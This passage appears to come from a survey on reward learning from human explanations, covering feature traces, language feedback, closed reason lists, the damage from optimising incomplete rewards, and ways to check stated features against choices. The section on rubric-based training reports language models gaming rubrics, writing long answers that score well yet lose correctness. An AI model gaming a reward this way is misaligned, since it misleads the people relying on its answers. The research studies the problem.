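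3. The robot assumes that the feature weakens along each trace, so that of any two points the earlier one has more of it. A trace of 39 points, the average length in one experiment, gives 741 such comparisons. The robot fits them with the formula for choices between two drives, using the value of the feature in place of the reward, so it tolerates some errors.
4. The robot also assumes that all the traces start at about the same high value and end at about the same low one. A neural network learns a function from the positions of the arm and the objects to a number that fits these assumptions.
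5. The robot adds this function to its list of features with a weight of zero. It then returns to the original push, adjusts the weight to account for it, and plans a new path.

The traces are one person's relative judgements, much like the statements Balog and colleagues recommend for films. They also separate what the feature is from how much it matters, which an ordinary demonstration of the task mixes together.

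Bobu and colleagues first tested the method on a real robot arm with seven joints, using traces from an expert who knew how the algorithm worked. They taught the robot six features, including distance from the table, distance from a laptop and distance from a person (with more room in front than to the side). They compared each learned feature with the true one at 10,000 positions of the arm. With ten traces, most of the learned features closely resembled the true ones, but the robot learned only the general shape of a complicated feature about not passing between two objects.

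They then removed one feature that mattered from the robot's list and compared their method, which learns from feature traces, with a network that learned the reward from demonstrations of the whole task and also had the known features. Their method learned rewards that were closer to the truth with any amount of data.

In the test with non-experts, 12 people taught three features in a simulator because the pandemic had ruled out using the real arm. Their features were much closer in quality to an expert's than to random ones. Rewards built on the participants' features still performed better than the network trained on demonstrations, even though an expert had given those demonstrations on the physical robot. The participants who taught all three features better than average were more certain, before they saw any results, that the robot had learned correctly. This is more encouraging than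 the finding that people's ratings of their self-insight don't predict how accurate it is, but it comes from a very small group.

All 12 participants had a technical background, and the researchers told them which feature to teach and showed them a picture of it. An expert also supplied the corrections that set the weights. The study therefore shows that people can teach a feature once they know what it is, but it did not test whether someone who has just pushed a robot away could work out which feature bothered them. Bobu and colleagues add that some features, such as comfort, may be too abstract to demonstrate.

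#### When the robot learns the wrong feature

Suppose the person always lifts the arm as they move it away from the laptop. Height and distance are then confounded in the traces, and the network may learn that being low is bad. When the robot returns to the original push, it updates only the weight of the feature that changed most, which after a lesson is the new feature. The whole update therefore goes to the mistaken feature, and the robot learns to carry the cup high over the laptop. If the original push also raised the arm a little, the mistaken feature accounts for the push, so nothing prompts the robot to ask again.

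In the experiments, the network similarly picked up accidental patterns when it received both the positions and the orientation of the arm, and the quality of some features fell significantly. An automatic rule for choosing between positions and orientation was right about 85% of the time, and the feature got worse when the rule chose wrong.

*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022), the journal version of the work, reports a less favourable result. The robots began with no features and had to learn up to three before they could learn the reward. The method beat the network trained on demonstrations when an expert taught the features, but had no reliable advantage when the 12 participants taught them. The comparison favoured the network, which again had an expert's demonstrations on the real arm, and the simulator made it hard for participants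 to judge distances. Still, Bobu and colleagues accept that very noisy or incorrect features may make the learned reward worse. They suggest that the robot could show people what it has learned, so that people can reject a bad feature.

### Translating phrases into changes of movement

Feature traces take effort, and people often find it easier to say what they want. In *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025) let people respond to a robot's movement with phrases such as "move farther from the stove". The robot learns in advance how phrases correspond to differences between movements, instead of looking each phrase up in a list of features.

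The training data consist of pairs of movements with a phrase that describes how the second differs from the first. If the second is quicker, the phrase might be "move faster", whether or not anyone would want that. One neural network turns each movement into a list of numbers, or vector, and a language model does the same for the phrase. Training adjusts both so that the vector for the phrase points in the same direction as the change from the first movement to the second:

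P(phrase p describes the change from A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−p · (b − a)))

where a, b and p are the vectors for the two movements and the phrase.

The robot can then learn what a particular person wants by showing them one movement, to which they reply with a phrase. The robot adds the phrase's vector to the movement's vector, and the sum represents an imaginary movement with the requested change. It assumes the person prefers this imaginary movement to the real one, and updates the reward function with the usual formula for choices.

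The robot also concludes that no other change would have helped as much, because the person could have asked for any change and chose this one. It takes other phrases from its collection and treats each as a smaller improvement. This relies on the same assumption as a feature query, that people name whatever matters most. In simulations, the robot learned best when it drew both conclusions. But the simulated users chose what to mention with a formula much like the one for feature answers, so they made only random errors. A real person who says "faster" because speed is easy to notice would lead the robot to underestimate how much everything else matters.

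Hirota and colleagues tested the translation in two simulated tasks, lifting a cube and pushing a button. On movements and phrases left out of training, the phrase pointed in the right direction in 84.9% of cases for lifting and 82.9% for pushing. The robot also needed fewer answers to learn a simulated user's preferences when the answers were phrases rather than comparisons.

In the main user study, ten people taught a real robot arm to pick up a spoon without hitting a pan. Each gave 20 phrases and, separately, made 20 comparisons, with half the group starting on each. Their ratings of the robot's best movement rose faster when it learned from phrases, and the difference was statistically significant. Each phrase took them 11.3% less time than each comparison, even counting the typing, because they had to watch only one movement instead of two. Nine were satisfied with the time phrases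 took, and one with the time comparisons took. But more people found comparisons convenient (eight) than phrases (six).

These results cover only a limited range of what people might say. The researchers created the training phrases by describing a few hand-made features (three for the spoon task) and using a language model to produce hundreds of variations. In effect, they moved the list of features from the menu to the training data. They acknowledge that the robot can handle only feedback about objects that appeared in training, and that each training phrase describes a change in one feature. They give "Be careful around that stove" as an example of ordinary speech that the method is not ready to handle.

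#### When a phrase points the wrong way

The translation step produces a vector for any phrase, even one that matches no feature the robot has learned. Suppose a person says "be careful around that stove" because they want the robot to keep farther away, but the phrase's vector is close to the one for "move slower". The robot then simulates a slower movement that passes just as close to the stove, and records that the person preferred it. It also records that keeping farther away would have been a smaller improvement, so the misunderstood phrase counts as evidence against the feature the person meant.

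In the simulated tests, the phrase pointed the wrong way in 15% to 17% of cases. As with feature answers, such errors do the most harm when they are consistent, as when the robot misreads the same phrase every time. People who use an ordinary word in an unusual sense are especially vulnerable to this, because the robot adapts its reward function to each person but learns one translation of the phrase for everybody.

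### Closed lists of reasons

Many systems have people choose reasons from a list instead of writing their own. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026), a person watches two clips of a simulated robot crossing rough ground, picks one, and ticks one or more reasons from a fixed set, such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" or "smoothness".

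In this system, the robot measures things such as its progress and its distance from obstacles, and a neural network turns these measurements into an internal summary. One part of the network uses the summary to score the clip, and another uses it to predict which tags the person ticked as reasons. The network learns which measurements go with a tag such as "safe clearance" instead of having each tag assigned to a particular feature, so a word that covers several features is less of a problem. A mistaken tag also does less harm than in the driving study, because it affects the reward only through the shared summary. In training, errors in predicting the tags count for a fifth as much as errors in predicting the choice.

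The data come from "dedicated human annotation" of 350 pairs of clips. Nayak and colleagues do not report who the annotators were, how many took part, or how the list of tags was drawn up, so it is unclear whether the tags are reasons ordinary users would give or reasons the researchers expected.

They also describe no "other" option and no space for comments. Suppose an annotator prefers a clip because the robot kept off a flower bed. They can tick the nearest tag, perhaps "safe clearance", which gives the network a false reason, or they can tick nothing, if the software allows it. The training formula counts every unticked tag as a "no", so the network would then learn that clearance, length and smoothness did not affect the choice. Neither answer shows that a reason is missing from the list. If none of the robot's measurements reflects the flower bed, adding a tag for it would not help,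 since the network would have nothing to connect the tag to.

The benefit of the tags is uncertain too. The researchers trained the reward model in four ways and used each version to guide a robot, with the learned reward weighted at 0.1 or 0.2 alongside the ordinary task reward. The "penalty" in the table discourages rewards that are very large or jump from moment to moment. Success means reaching the goal without a collision. The last two columns show how often three annotators preferred the robot's path in blind comparisons.

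| What the reward model learned from | Success, weight 0.1 | Success, weight 0.2 | Preferred, weight 0.1 | Preferred, weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 66.7% | 65.0% | 33.1% | 23.1% |
| Choices and reasons | 73.3% | 68.3% | 65.4% | 66.6% |
| Choices, with the penalty | 75.0% | 81.7% | 68.3% | 81.8% |
| Choices and reasons, with the penalty | 78.3% | 73.3% | 67.2% | 80.0% |

Reasons helped a great deal when the model had only choices to learn from, but the penalty alone, which requires nothing from the annotators, did better on all four measures. Adding reasons to the penalty raised the success rate at one weight, lowered it at the other, and made almost no difference to what the annotators preferred. It did increase the robot's average clearance from obstacles at both weights, from 1.80 to 1.99 and from 2.05 to 2.18, though only the second increase was larger than the variation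 between runs. A closed list would be most likely to help with clearance, because "safe clearance" was one of the tags and the robot also measured its distance from obstacles.

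## How much damage can a trusted wrong answer do?

A wrong feature answer harms nobody until a system uses the learned reward function to decide what to do. A car that slightly overrates speed may still rank most pairs of ordinary drives as its passenger would. But planning a route can turn this small error into a large error in behaviour, because the car searches for the drive with the highest learned score. A drive can score very highly because it is good or because the reward function overrates it. The harder the car searches, the more extreme the drives it finds, and the less likely the passenger is to have judged anything similar.

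### Ten units of effort

Suppose a person cares about two features, a and b, and a system has ten units of effort to divide between them. The true value of the result is √a + √b, so each extra unit spent on a feature adds less than the one before. When asked what mattered, the person named only a, so the system learns to score results by √a. The system starts with 2 units on a, 5 on b and 3 unused.

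| Effort on a | Effort on b | Learned score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 1.41 | 3.65 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

The system first puts the unused effort into *a*, which raises both the learned score and the true value. Once all ten units are in use, *a* can rise only if *b* falls. The true value then declines, slowly at first. Moving the last unit from *b* to *a* raises the learned score by 0.16 but lowers the true value by 0.84, which leaves the person worse off than at the start.

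The person's answer was reasonable when they gave it. With 2 units on a and 5 on b, a little more effort on a was worth about 1.6 times as much as the same effort on b. Once the two features were equal, effort on b became worth more, but the system kept using the old answer.

### The general result

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses this problem for any number of features, which it calls attributes. In its model, the person always prefers more of each feature, but the features draw on the same limited resources, and each has a minimum value. The person gives the system a reward function that covers only some of the features, and the system increases that reward as far as it can.

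They prove that if this process settles on a final state, every unnamed feature ends up at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the system could improve its score by lowering that feature slightly and using the freed resources to raise a named one. This is why b ends at zero in the example.

A feature at its minimum is not always disastrous, but a further theorem gives two conditions under which it is. The minimum of an unnamed feature must be low enough, and pushing the world too far in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. If both conditions hold, optimising the incomplete reward eventually brings the true value below any given level, whatever method the system uses. The second condition holds, for example, when features have certain kinds of diminishing returns.

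The ten-unit example cannot show losses of this size, because effort on b stops at zero. Suppose b is a bank balance with a large overdraft limit, and each extra unit of debt hurts more than the last. The system would keep borrowing to raise a, and only the overdraft limit would cap the harm.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the result with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but reward it only for the first two. True value rises at first and later falls below its starting level. In their simulation, this happened whichever two of the four features they rewarded.

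Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the theorem is a poor guide to when such failures occur. It guarantees a loss only if the floor is low enough, and with a higher floor, optimisation can leave the person better off. If the system in the ten-unit example had started with 2 units on each feature, true value would have risen from 2.83 to 3.16, even though b fell to zero. The theorem also excludes every case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get, although optimisation still does harm in the ten-unit example, which has such a limit.

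### Wasting effort and giving things up

The model covers omission, where the reward leaves out something the person values. False naming does damage differently, by making the system spend effort on something worthless. We can compare the two by adding a third feature, c, which has no true value but competes for the same ten units. Each feature in the reward contributes the square root of its amount, with equal weight.

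| Features in the reward | Effort on a, b and c | True value |
|---|---|---|
| a and b (correct) | 5, 5, 0 | 4.47 |
| a, b and c (false naming) | 3.3, 3.3, 3.3 | 3.65 |
| a only (omission) | 10, 0, 0 | 3.16 |
| a and c (both errors) | 5, 0, 5 | 2.24 |

False naming does less damage than omission here because b still has some weight in the reward, so the system never abandons it completely. But false naming does more damage if the learner gives c twice the weight of the others. The system then puts two-thirds of its effort into c, and true value falls to 2.58. A feature query that accepts only one answer makes the combined error more likely.

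A person may also name something that matters only as a means to an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream for her health and may dislike the taste. An assistant that concludes she enjoys vegetables will serve her more of them, when it should look for a healthier ice cream.

In a simple environment, even a small reward for the means to a goal can provably produce the worst possible outcome. Suppose the goal is worth 100 points, but the system can reach it only about once in 1,000 steps, after passing through an intermediate state worth −1 point. Pursuing the goal earns about 0.1 points per step. If the learner wrongly gives the intermediate state a reward of 5, the system can earn 5 points per step under the learned reward by staying there forever. The person then loses 1 point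 at every step and never reaches the goal. This can happen only if the goal is hard to revisit and the system can remain in the intermediate state.

Even a complete list of features may not be enough if the learner gets their relative importance wrong. In the ten-unit example, halving the weight on b leads the learner to put 8 units into a and 2 into b, which loses only 5% of the best possible value. But if the true value is 2a + b and the learned score is a + 2b, the learner puts everything into b and achieves half of the best possible value.

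*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version. In some states, no feature can rise without another falling. If even one of these states is terrible for people, then some reward function that values every correct feature will lead a powerful optimiser to it. In the paper's example, a restaurant system is rewarded for both customer satisfaction and the number of meals served, but sacrifices satisfaction completely to serve more meals. The paper does not show that a learner is likely to end up with such a reward function.

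### Why asking again confirms the mistake

An engineer might check a learned reward by showing the person the weights and asking whether they look right. In the ten-unit example, the person will probably say yes, because they said that feature a mattered and the learner gave it all the weight. The check compares the person's explanation with a reward function built from that explanation.

Repeating the question can make the learner more confident without making it more accurate. In the earlier driving example, the answer "speed" multiplied the odds of the hurried hypothesis by 4.48. If the learner asks about the same pair of drives three times and counts each answer as new evidence, the odds reach 90 to 1, although it has learned only that the passenger gives a consistent explanation.

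People may even defend a preference they never expressed. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI replies and then explain why. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the reply they had rejected, labeled as their choice. People didn't notice the swap in 91% of these 200 cases. One participant praised the "specific and accurate information" in a reply they had rejected.

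This experiment suggests that a fluent justification is weak evidence that the learner has recorded the right preference. It does not show directly that people would accept a false account of their weights, because it tested whether they noticed a swapped reply. The text was also unfamiliar, people could not see the two replies side by side on the second page, and some of their explanations still matched their original choice.

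Wrong answers may not show up in the usual performance figures. Wu trained reward models on comparisons after randomly reversing some of the answers. Reversing 10% lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. With half reversed, the answers contained no information about which reply was better. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 64 replies then worked no better than choosing at random, even though the chosen reply's score still rose as the number of candidates grew. Wu measured quality with another reward model, trained on the original answers, so the experiment did not measure human satisfaction.

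A short trial may not reveal the error either. If the person in the ten-unit example inspects the result when both features have 5 units, they will see a clear improvement and may let the system continue. To find the error, the learner needs the person's choices between options that separate a from b, or their reactions to what happens when b runs low.

### When the damage stays small

#### The system optimises weakly

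In the ten-unit example, the person becomes worse off than at the start only when less than about 0.3 units remain on b. Stopping earlier would avoid that loss, but the system cannot tell from the learned score when to stop. Cross and colleagues suggest designs such as quantilizers, which choose from a top-scoring share of the available actions instead of always taking the highest-scoring one.

Optimising a flawed measure further can be merely useless, or it can do harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the outcome depends on how often the measure differs from the true goal by an extreme amount. If huge errors are relatively common, the top-scoring options are more likely to have scored well because of an error.

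#### The features do not compete

If a and b drew on separate resources, the system could raise a to 10 and leave b at 5, for a true value of 5.40. The person would then lose only the improvements to b that the system never tried to make because of the omission.

Competition between features does not always cause harm. Neth gives an example in which two features share five units and the true value is x + 2y. A reward that covers only y leads the system to put all five units into y, which is also the best choice for the person.

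Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that engineers could, in theory, prevent the harm by making the system leave every unnamed feature unchanged. If the reward values the named features correctly while the others stay fixed, any increase in the learned score is a real improvement. Starting with 2 units on a and 5 on b, the system would raise a to 5 and leave b at 5. In practice, it is hard to make a system protect features nobody has listed.

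#### People keep correcting the system

Regular feedback also helps, but not with every kind of system. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first consider a system that might destroy a large amount of an unnamed feature for a tiny gain in a named one. The only safe instruction for such a system is to switch off immediately.

A better result is possible if the system is efficient, meaning that it gives up an unnamed feature only to benefit a named one. Suppose the person names the features with the highest *sensitivity*, which is the extra true value gained per unit of resources in the current state. Any small enough change that raises the learned score then also raises the true value. The person can update the list after each change if the system moves slowly enough. In the ten-unit example, the person would name feature *a* and then stop the system once the two features were equal.

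Combining both remedies gives the strongest guarantee. At each step, the reward covers the most and least sensitive features, and the system holds all the others fixed. Under the model's assumptions, this leads to the best possible state.

These guarantees require people to know which features matter most at each step, and research on self-insight gives reason to doubt that they always do. People need less self-knowledge to react to results. Alice, who designed the flight-shopping assistant, forgot to mention overnight flights, but she will object when it books one. Relying on such objections works well when a mistake is a $3 annoyance, but badly when it causes harm that nobody can undo.

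### What experiments have observed

Researchers have seen a similar pattern in language models trained with *rubrics*, which are checklists of stated criteria for a good answer. One model checks how many criteria another model's answers meet, and training rewards the answering model for meeting more of them.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model this way to answer medical questions. Three leading AI models compared its answers with those it gave before training. The judges preferred the trained model for 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original for 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

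The content of the rubrics may explain this. In a sample the researchers classified, about 90% of the weight was on including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% was on being correct or leaving things out. This resembles omission, though the researchers say their analysis does not establish the cause.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports an even larger reversal. Training on medical rubrics raised a model's rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by doctors, which the training had not used, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever," the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case. One of them was not to bury the referral in a long answer.

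Missing criteria were only part of the problem. The rubric also added up points, so a model could leave out the most important advice and make up the score by satisfying easier criteria. When the researchers grouped the same criteria and counted a group only if the answer met every criterion in it, they recovered a third of the loss. Weaker optimisation was less useful, because a penalty for moving away from the original model restored the score on the doctors' criteria only when it was strong enough to stop the model from learning.

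The harm also depended on the task. Two AI judges who did not see the rubrics preferred the untrained model in medicine and disagreed in science. They preferred the trained model in dialogue and chose it almost every time in writing.

AI models judged the final answers in all these tests, including how well they met the doctors' criteria. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures reward hacking with a stronger AI judge, but cautions that this judge "is not ground truth". The training rubrics were also not people's explanations of their own choices. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have built a reward from people's stated reasons, optimised it hard and then asked people to judge the result, so the harm from wrong feature answers is predicted by theory but not yet observed.

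The closest test with people is still the 2018 driving study, in which participants usually preferred the car trained with answers about features. But that car also learned from their comparisons, and its reward used only a short list of familiar features.

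## How can a learner check a named feature against comparisons?

A learner that collects both comparisons and feature answers has two kinds of evidence about the same weights, so it can use one to test the other. If a passenger says speed decides their choices but keeps picking the slower drive with more room, the answers, the choices or the learner's model of them must be wrong. The simplest check uses only the data the learner already has. Other checks need specially designed pairs of options, or a model of how people come to name the wrong feature.

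### Does the feature favour the chosen option?

A feature can explain a choice only if it counted in favour of the chosen option. Suppose drive A keeps a gap one unit larger, drive B is one unit faster, and the passenger picks A and says "speed". Both the cautious and the hurried hypotheses from the driving example put a positive weight on speed, so speed favoured B. The choice of A multiplies the odds of the cautious hypothesis by 4.48. The feature formula doesn't account for which option a feature favours, so the answer "speed" divides those odds by 4.48 and returns the learner to even odds. The stricter rule that Basu and colleagues considered does apply this check, and under it neither hypothesis could produce the answer "speed".

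An answer that seems to contradict the choice may be a mistake, which the learner could discard while keeping the evidence from the choice, or it may mean that the learner has too few hypotheses. A passenger who dislikes speed, with a weight of −2 on it and 0.5 on the gap, would pick A with probability 0.92 and then name speed with probability 0.82. For this passenger, naming speed is a sensible answer. The check is therefore most reliable when the learner already knows whether people want more or less of a feature, as with the gap, since few passengers want a smaller one.

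Wrong answers often pass this check. When drive A has both the larger gap and the higher speed, "speed" and "gap" both pass. If the chosen option is better on four of seven features, a person who names features at random will pass 57% of the time.

### Setting the features against each other

For a stronger test, the learner can show the passenger pairs of drives that differ only in speed. A passenger who gives speed no weight will pick the faster drive about half the time, and has only a 1 in 32 chance of picking it five times in a row. Consistent choices therefore show that speed matters to the passenger.

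Choices between drives that differ only in speed do not show that speed decided the original choice. A cautious passenger likes speed a little and would pick the faster drive 62% of the time, compared with 88% for a hurried passenger. One choice of the faster drive multiplies the odds that the passenger is hurried by only 1.4, and five multiply them by 5.7. To find out which feature matters more, the learner has to offer a larger gap in one drive and a higher speed in the other. A cautious passenger picks the larger gap 82% of the time and a hurried one 18% of the time, so each choice of the larger gap multiplies the odds that the passenger is cautious by 4.48.

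One such choice cancels one "speed" answer like the one in the original example. Suppose the passenger has compared five pairs in which one drive was a unit better on both features, and has said "speed" each time. If the learner treats the answers as independent, the five together shift the odds by a factor of 4.48 to the fifth power.

| Evidence so far | Odds of hurried to cautious |
|---|---|
| Five choices of the drive that is better on both features | 1 to 1 |
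| The same, with five "speed" answers | 1,808 to 1 |
| Then one choice of the larger gap over the higher speed | 403 to 1 |
| Then three such choices in total | 20 to 1 |
| Then five such choices in total | 1 to 1 |

The odds are even at the top of the table because the learner has no evidence that separates the hypotheses, and even at the bottom because it has strong evidence for both. Five answers that conflict with five choices are about 1,808 times less probable under either hypothesis than five answers and five choices that agree would be under the correct one. A learner that stores only the odds can't distinguish this conflict from a lack of evidence.

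If gap and speed always increase together, perhaps because an emptier road allows more of both, no comparison can counter the "speed" answers. As in the original example, the choices are equally likely whether the person cares about gap or speed. The learner needs a simulator, or some other way to produce drives in which the two vary separately.

### Editing the options

Features are easier to separate in text, because an editor can change one property of a reply and leave most of the rest alone. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses such edits to test explanations of a reward model's behaviour, rather than a person's choices. A reward model is a neural network that scores AI replies.

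Researchers train a language model to compare two replies and describe what the higher-scoring one does more, such as "Directly answers the question before providing additional context". A second language model then adds that behaviour to the lower-scoring reply and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. The explanation passes if the lower-scoring reply's score rises and the higher-scoring reply's score falls. For the question "Why can cattle fly?", adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of a poor reply raised its score from 0.30 to 3.03, and removing the direct opening from a good reply lowered its score from 7.06 to 5.75.

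He and colleagues also trained the explainer on the results, rewarding it for descriptions that passed in both directions. The table gives the results for one of their three reward models, using the smallest explainer. The last column shows how often the explanations correctly predicted which reply the reward model preferred.

| Source of the explanation | Passed when added | Passed when removed | Passed both | Predicted the preference |
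|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of attributes | 27.4% | 28.3% | 21.1% | 74.5% |
| GPT-4o, in its own words | 45.6% | 43.5% | 35.6% | 74.6% |
| Explainer, before training on the test results | 45.0% | 42.5% | 32.3% | 73.6% |
| Explainer, after training on them | 65.3% | 58.6% | 48.4% | 91.6% |

GPT-4o also picked the attributes in the first row, so the same model gave better explanations when it wrote its own than when it chose from a list. This supports the earlier concern about closed lists of reasons. The best explanations nearly always predicted the preference, but they passed both edits less than half the time. An explanation can describe a real difference between two replies and predict the winner even though the score depended on a different one. Similarly, when one drive is better on everything, the answer "speed" predicts the choice even if the person chose it for another reason.

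Some edits also changed more than the intended feature. For the question "Why are waves always on land?", the editor replaced an irrelevant question about the moon with one asking which kind of wave the user meant. The score rose by 2.47, and removing the moon question may account for part of the increase. The effect of an edit also varied between replies. Adding a description of a MacBook's physical structure raised the score by 5.73 for a reply that had wrongly said the computer has four legs, while removing such a description from a correct reply lowered the score by only 0.69. If the score were a weighted sum of features, edits of the same size would change it by the same amount in both replies.

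Testing people this way would take much more effort than testing a reward model. The model gives the same score every time and can score any number of edited replies, whereas a person has to read each one and may choose differently on another day. A learner could therefore test only the few feature answers that had changed its estimates most.

### Predicting choices the learner has not seen

The learner can also check whether feature answers help it predict the person's choices. It sets aside some of their comparisons, then fits one reward function to the remaining comparisons alone and another to those comparisons plus the feature answers. If the second predicts the set-aside comparisons better, the answers contained useful information.

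In the car example, when the passenger must choose between a drive with a larger gap and one with a higher speed, a learner with no feature answers gives the larger gap a probability of 0.5. After five "speed" answers, that probability falls to 0.18. If the passenger then keeps choosing the larger gap, the answers have made the predictions worse. But when one drive is better on both features, the learner gives it a probability of 0.92 with or without the answers, so held-out choices of that kind cannot reveal the error, no matter how many the learner collects.

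Chen and colleagues found that stated priorities and reasons did not reliably pass this test in the PRISM data. But in *Attribute Processing in Choice Experiments*, a conference abstract, adding people's statements about which attributes were important to them significantly improved the fit of a model of their choices, even after a penalty for complexity. For every attribute, people who called it important also had larger weights on it. The researchers tested the model on the same choices they had used to fit it, which is easier than predicting new ones, so these results are weaker evidence than successful predictions would be.

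#### A score for agreement

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a single number for how well a reward function matches a person's comparisons. They call it the *trajectory alignment coefficient*, a trajectory being one complete run of behaviour, such as a drive:

coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X) · (P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

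In their example, a car earns 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A fourth option ends in a safe drive 90% of the time and a crash 10% of the time, so its expected reward is 0.9 · 10 − 0.1 · 50 = 4. The reward function therefore ranks this gamble above staying parked, but a person would probably rather stay parked. The reward function and the person agree on the other five of the six possible pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67.

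The reward function scores 0.67 even though it is wrong about the one pair that decides whether the car takes a one-in-ten risk of crashing. The coefficient counts all pairs equally, so a learner that uses it should also look at which pairs the reward function gets wrong.

Eleven people with experience of reinforcement learning chose between reward functions for a simulated creature that has to eat and drink. When they saw only the reward functions, they picked the one that trained the better creature 65% of the time. This rose to 93% when they also saw the coefficient, and to 95% with a plot of where the rankings differed. Without the coefficient, more than half of them did no better than chance, which is further evidence that reading a list of weights is a poor way to check them. However, participants had to match an "expert" ranking that Muslimani and colleagues had generated from the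 task's own measure of success rather than collected from a person, so it contained none of the inconsistencies of real preferences.

In a follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set eight weights for a simulated lunar lander. One of the researchers had chosen the better landing in each of 148 pairs, and participants saw 15 of these pairs. All 11 could check whether their weights ranked each pair correctly, and six also saw the coefficient. Landers trained on those six people's weights landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the other five. With such small groups and standard errors of 18 and 20 percentage points, the true difference could be much smaller.

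Neither study involved feature answers, but a learner could compute the coefficient with and without them. If adding the answers lowers agreement with the person's comparisons, the answers conflict with those comparisons. Muslimani and colleagues warn that a narrow set of trajectories may hide a mismatch elsewhere, and recommend including different kinds of behaviour. In the creature task, coefficients based on 12 varied trajectories closely tracked those based on 1,200.

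### A passenger who often just says "speed"

The checks so far detect a conflict but do not show how much to discount the answer. The learner needs a model of how answers go wrong to work that out. The calculation below is an illustration, not a published result.

Suppose that half the time the passenger says "speed" simply because speed is the salient feature, and otherwise answers according to the feature formula. On a pair in which one drive is a unit better on both features, the probabilities are:

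P("speed", if cautious) = 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.18 = 0.59

P("speed", if hurried) = 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.82 = 0.91

One "speed" answer now shifts the odds by only 1.54 to 1, and five shift them by 8.6 to 1 instead of 1,808 to 1. Two choices of the larger gap over the higher speed are enough to outweigh those five answers. A "gap" answer still shifts the odds by the full 4.48 to 1, because in this model nobody says "gap" out of habit.

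| Share of answers that name speed out of habit | Five "speed" answers, odds for hurried | One "gap" answer, odds for cautious |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,808 to 1 | 4.48 to 1 |
| 25% | 55 to 1 | 4.48 to 1 |
| 50% | 8.6 to 1 | 4.48 to 1 |
| 75% | 2.5 to 1 | 4.48 to 1 |

Lowering the rationality coefficient instead would discount the surprising answer as heavily as the predictable one. A coefficient of 0.29 reduces the weight of five "speed" answers to the same 8.6 to 1, but it also reduces the weight of a "gap" answer to 1.54 to 1.

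The learner can estimate how often a passenger names speed out of habit by asking about pairs of drives that have the same speed. Speed cannot have decided those choices, so frequent "speed" answers suggest habit. They may also mean that the passenger uses the word for something else, such as hard acceleration.

The result also depends on whether automatic answers vary from question to question or from passenger to passenger. The calculation assumes that each answer has a fresh 50% chance of being automatic. Suppose instead that half of all passengers always say "speed" and the other half always follow the feature formula. Five "speed" answers then shift the odds by a factor of only 1.4, because the passenger is probably one of those who always say it. But if one of the five answers is "gap", the passenger must be following the formula. The other four answers then count fully as evidence,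 and the odds become 90 to 1 in favour of the hurried hypothesis. Hearing "gap" once therefore makes the learner more confident that the passenger cares about speed. Real habits are less absolute, but the example shows how much the conclusion can depend on an assumption that a few answers cannot test.

Some training methods tolerate wrong answers without modelling them in detail. In *Soft-TAC*, a method that Muslimani and colleagues derive from their coefficient, a single comparison can add at most 2 to the training loss, however wrong the reward function's prediction is. Under the usual loss, a mistake adds more when the predicted difference is larger. They prove that, in an idealised limit, wrong labels do not change the best reward function as long as each comparison is more likely to be labelled correctly than incorrectly. The theorem concerns choices, but a method that treated feature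 answers as labels would need the same condition. Salient naming can violate it, as in the example, where a cautious passenger gives the wrong answer 59% of the time.

### Treating the answer as a symptom

Economists have developed a related approach for surveys that ask which attributes people ignored. In a study of Sydney drivers, Hess and Hensher used people's statements to explain their choices. This can mislead. For example, a driver whose employer pays for tolls might take toll roads and truthfully say that they ignored the toll. The employer's payments caused both the choices and the statement, but the survey never recorded them, so the statement could be mistaken for the cause of the choices.

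Hess and Hensher (2013), in *Making use of respondent reported processing information to understand attribute importance*, treat a person's statement that they ignored an attribute as something the model has to explain. They assume that each attribute has a hidden importance for each person. When that importance is low, the person gives the attribute less weight and is more likely to say that they ignored it. The statement is therefore a noisy sign of low importance.

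In an invented example, half of all drivers give tolls a weight of magnitude 0.9 and half give them 0.3. In the first group, 5% say they ignored tolls, compared with 40% in the second. Before asking, the learner's expected weight is 0.6. If a driver says they ignored tolls, the probability that they belong to the second group rises to 89%, and the expected weight falls to 0.37. If they say they considered tolls, the expected weight rises to 0.67. The learner can still revise either estimate as it sees more choices. If it instead fixed the weight at zero whenever a driver said "ignored", later choices could not change that weight.

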